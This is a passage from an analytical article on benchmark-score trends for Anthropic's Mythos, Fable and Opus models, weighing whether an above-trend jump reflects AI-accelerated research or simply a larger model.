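| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 167 | +1.7 |

OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's estimated score within 16 days, and Anthropic's Opus series took about three and a half months. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the series gained 6.6 points in 169 days, or 14 points a year, the same pace as the industry.

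Progress within the Mythos family was no faster. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of a single model, with Fable 5 carrying extra safeguards, so Fable 5's score is a fair guide to the family's progress. It was only 1 to 2 points above the estimates for Mythos Preview two months earlier. The uncertainty in each score is larger than that difference, but a slope of 67 points a year would have added more than 11 points in that time. The later scores fit a one-time rise much better than a lasting change in slope.

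Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 is a stronger candidate for a break in the industry's trend. Extending Epoch AI's September line to that date gives about 168, which puts Fable 5.2 five months ahead of the line and at the upper edge of the 90% prediction interval. Some of the excess may come from revisions to the scale, since Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives that model a score of 157 instead of 155.9 and lists 173 as the best score of any model.

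### What could have caused it

Anthropic had a particular reason to ask why Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, which is a separate question from whether it was. Its safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one, so a slope ratio of 2 or more might look like evidence that AI had reached it. Anthropic accepts that its trend bent upwards, but gives four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

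Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from interviews. The people behind the advances it could identify said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Outsiders can't verify this because Anthropic keeps the details confidential, though it gave external reviewers more information.

Mythos Preview also came too late to have caused its own jump. Any AI help must have come from models that existed while Anthropic was building it, and its own effect on research could appear only in later models.

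Anthropic's third argument is that progress speeds up less than the work does, because large tests of ideas also need computing power. In a staff survey, the geometric mean estimate was that Mythos Preview made people four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculates that this speeds up overall progress by less than a factor of 2, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large, or roughly 40-fold. If the pace of progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, those figures imply that a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.3.

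Todd's figures imply a stronger link. He estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make progress 1.2 times as fast. Under the same assumption, a fourfold productivity gain would make progress 1.7 times as fast, and a sixfold gain would double its speed. Anthropic's conclusion still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

The survey figure is itself doubtful. Taken literally, it would mean that AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers that very unlikely, and Todd reports that Greenblatt's own estimate is about 1.6 times. If Greenblatt is right, AI research assistance is even less able to explain the jump.

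Finally, Anthropic followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than it first seemed or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic admits that checking only the positive claims introduces some selection bias.

The model's size is a more plausible cause. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, so Todd infers that it was about five times as large. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz also attributes the return to the old line to size. He thinks Mythos Preview was above the line because Anthropic had learned to make use of a larger model, and perhaps because the company tested it after a longer delay than usual. If size was the cause, scores would rise once, as the later scores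 suggest, and a further jump would need another unusual increase in size. Todd also thinks it plausible that the result was a fluke or that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.

The Opus 4.7 result is limited evidence about AI-driven research because nine days is far too short for Mythos Preview to have changed how Anthropic developed the next model, although staff had been using it internally for longer. The steady pace of the Opus series up to July is more informative, but any speed-up from AI assistance may not have reached a finished model by then.
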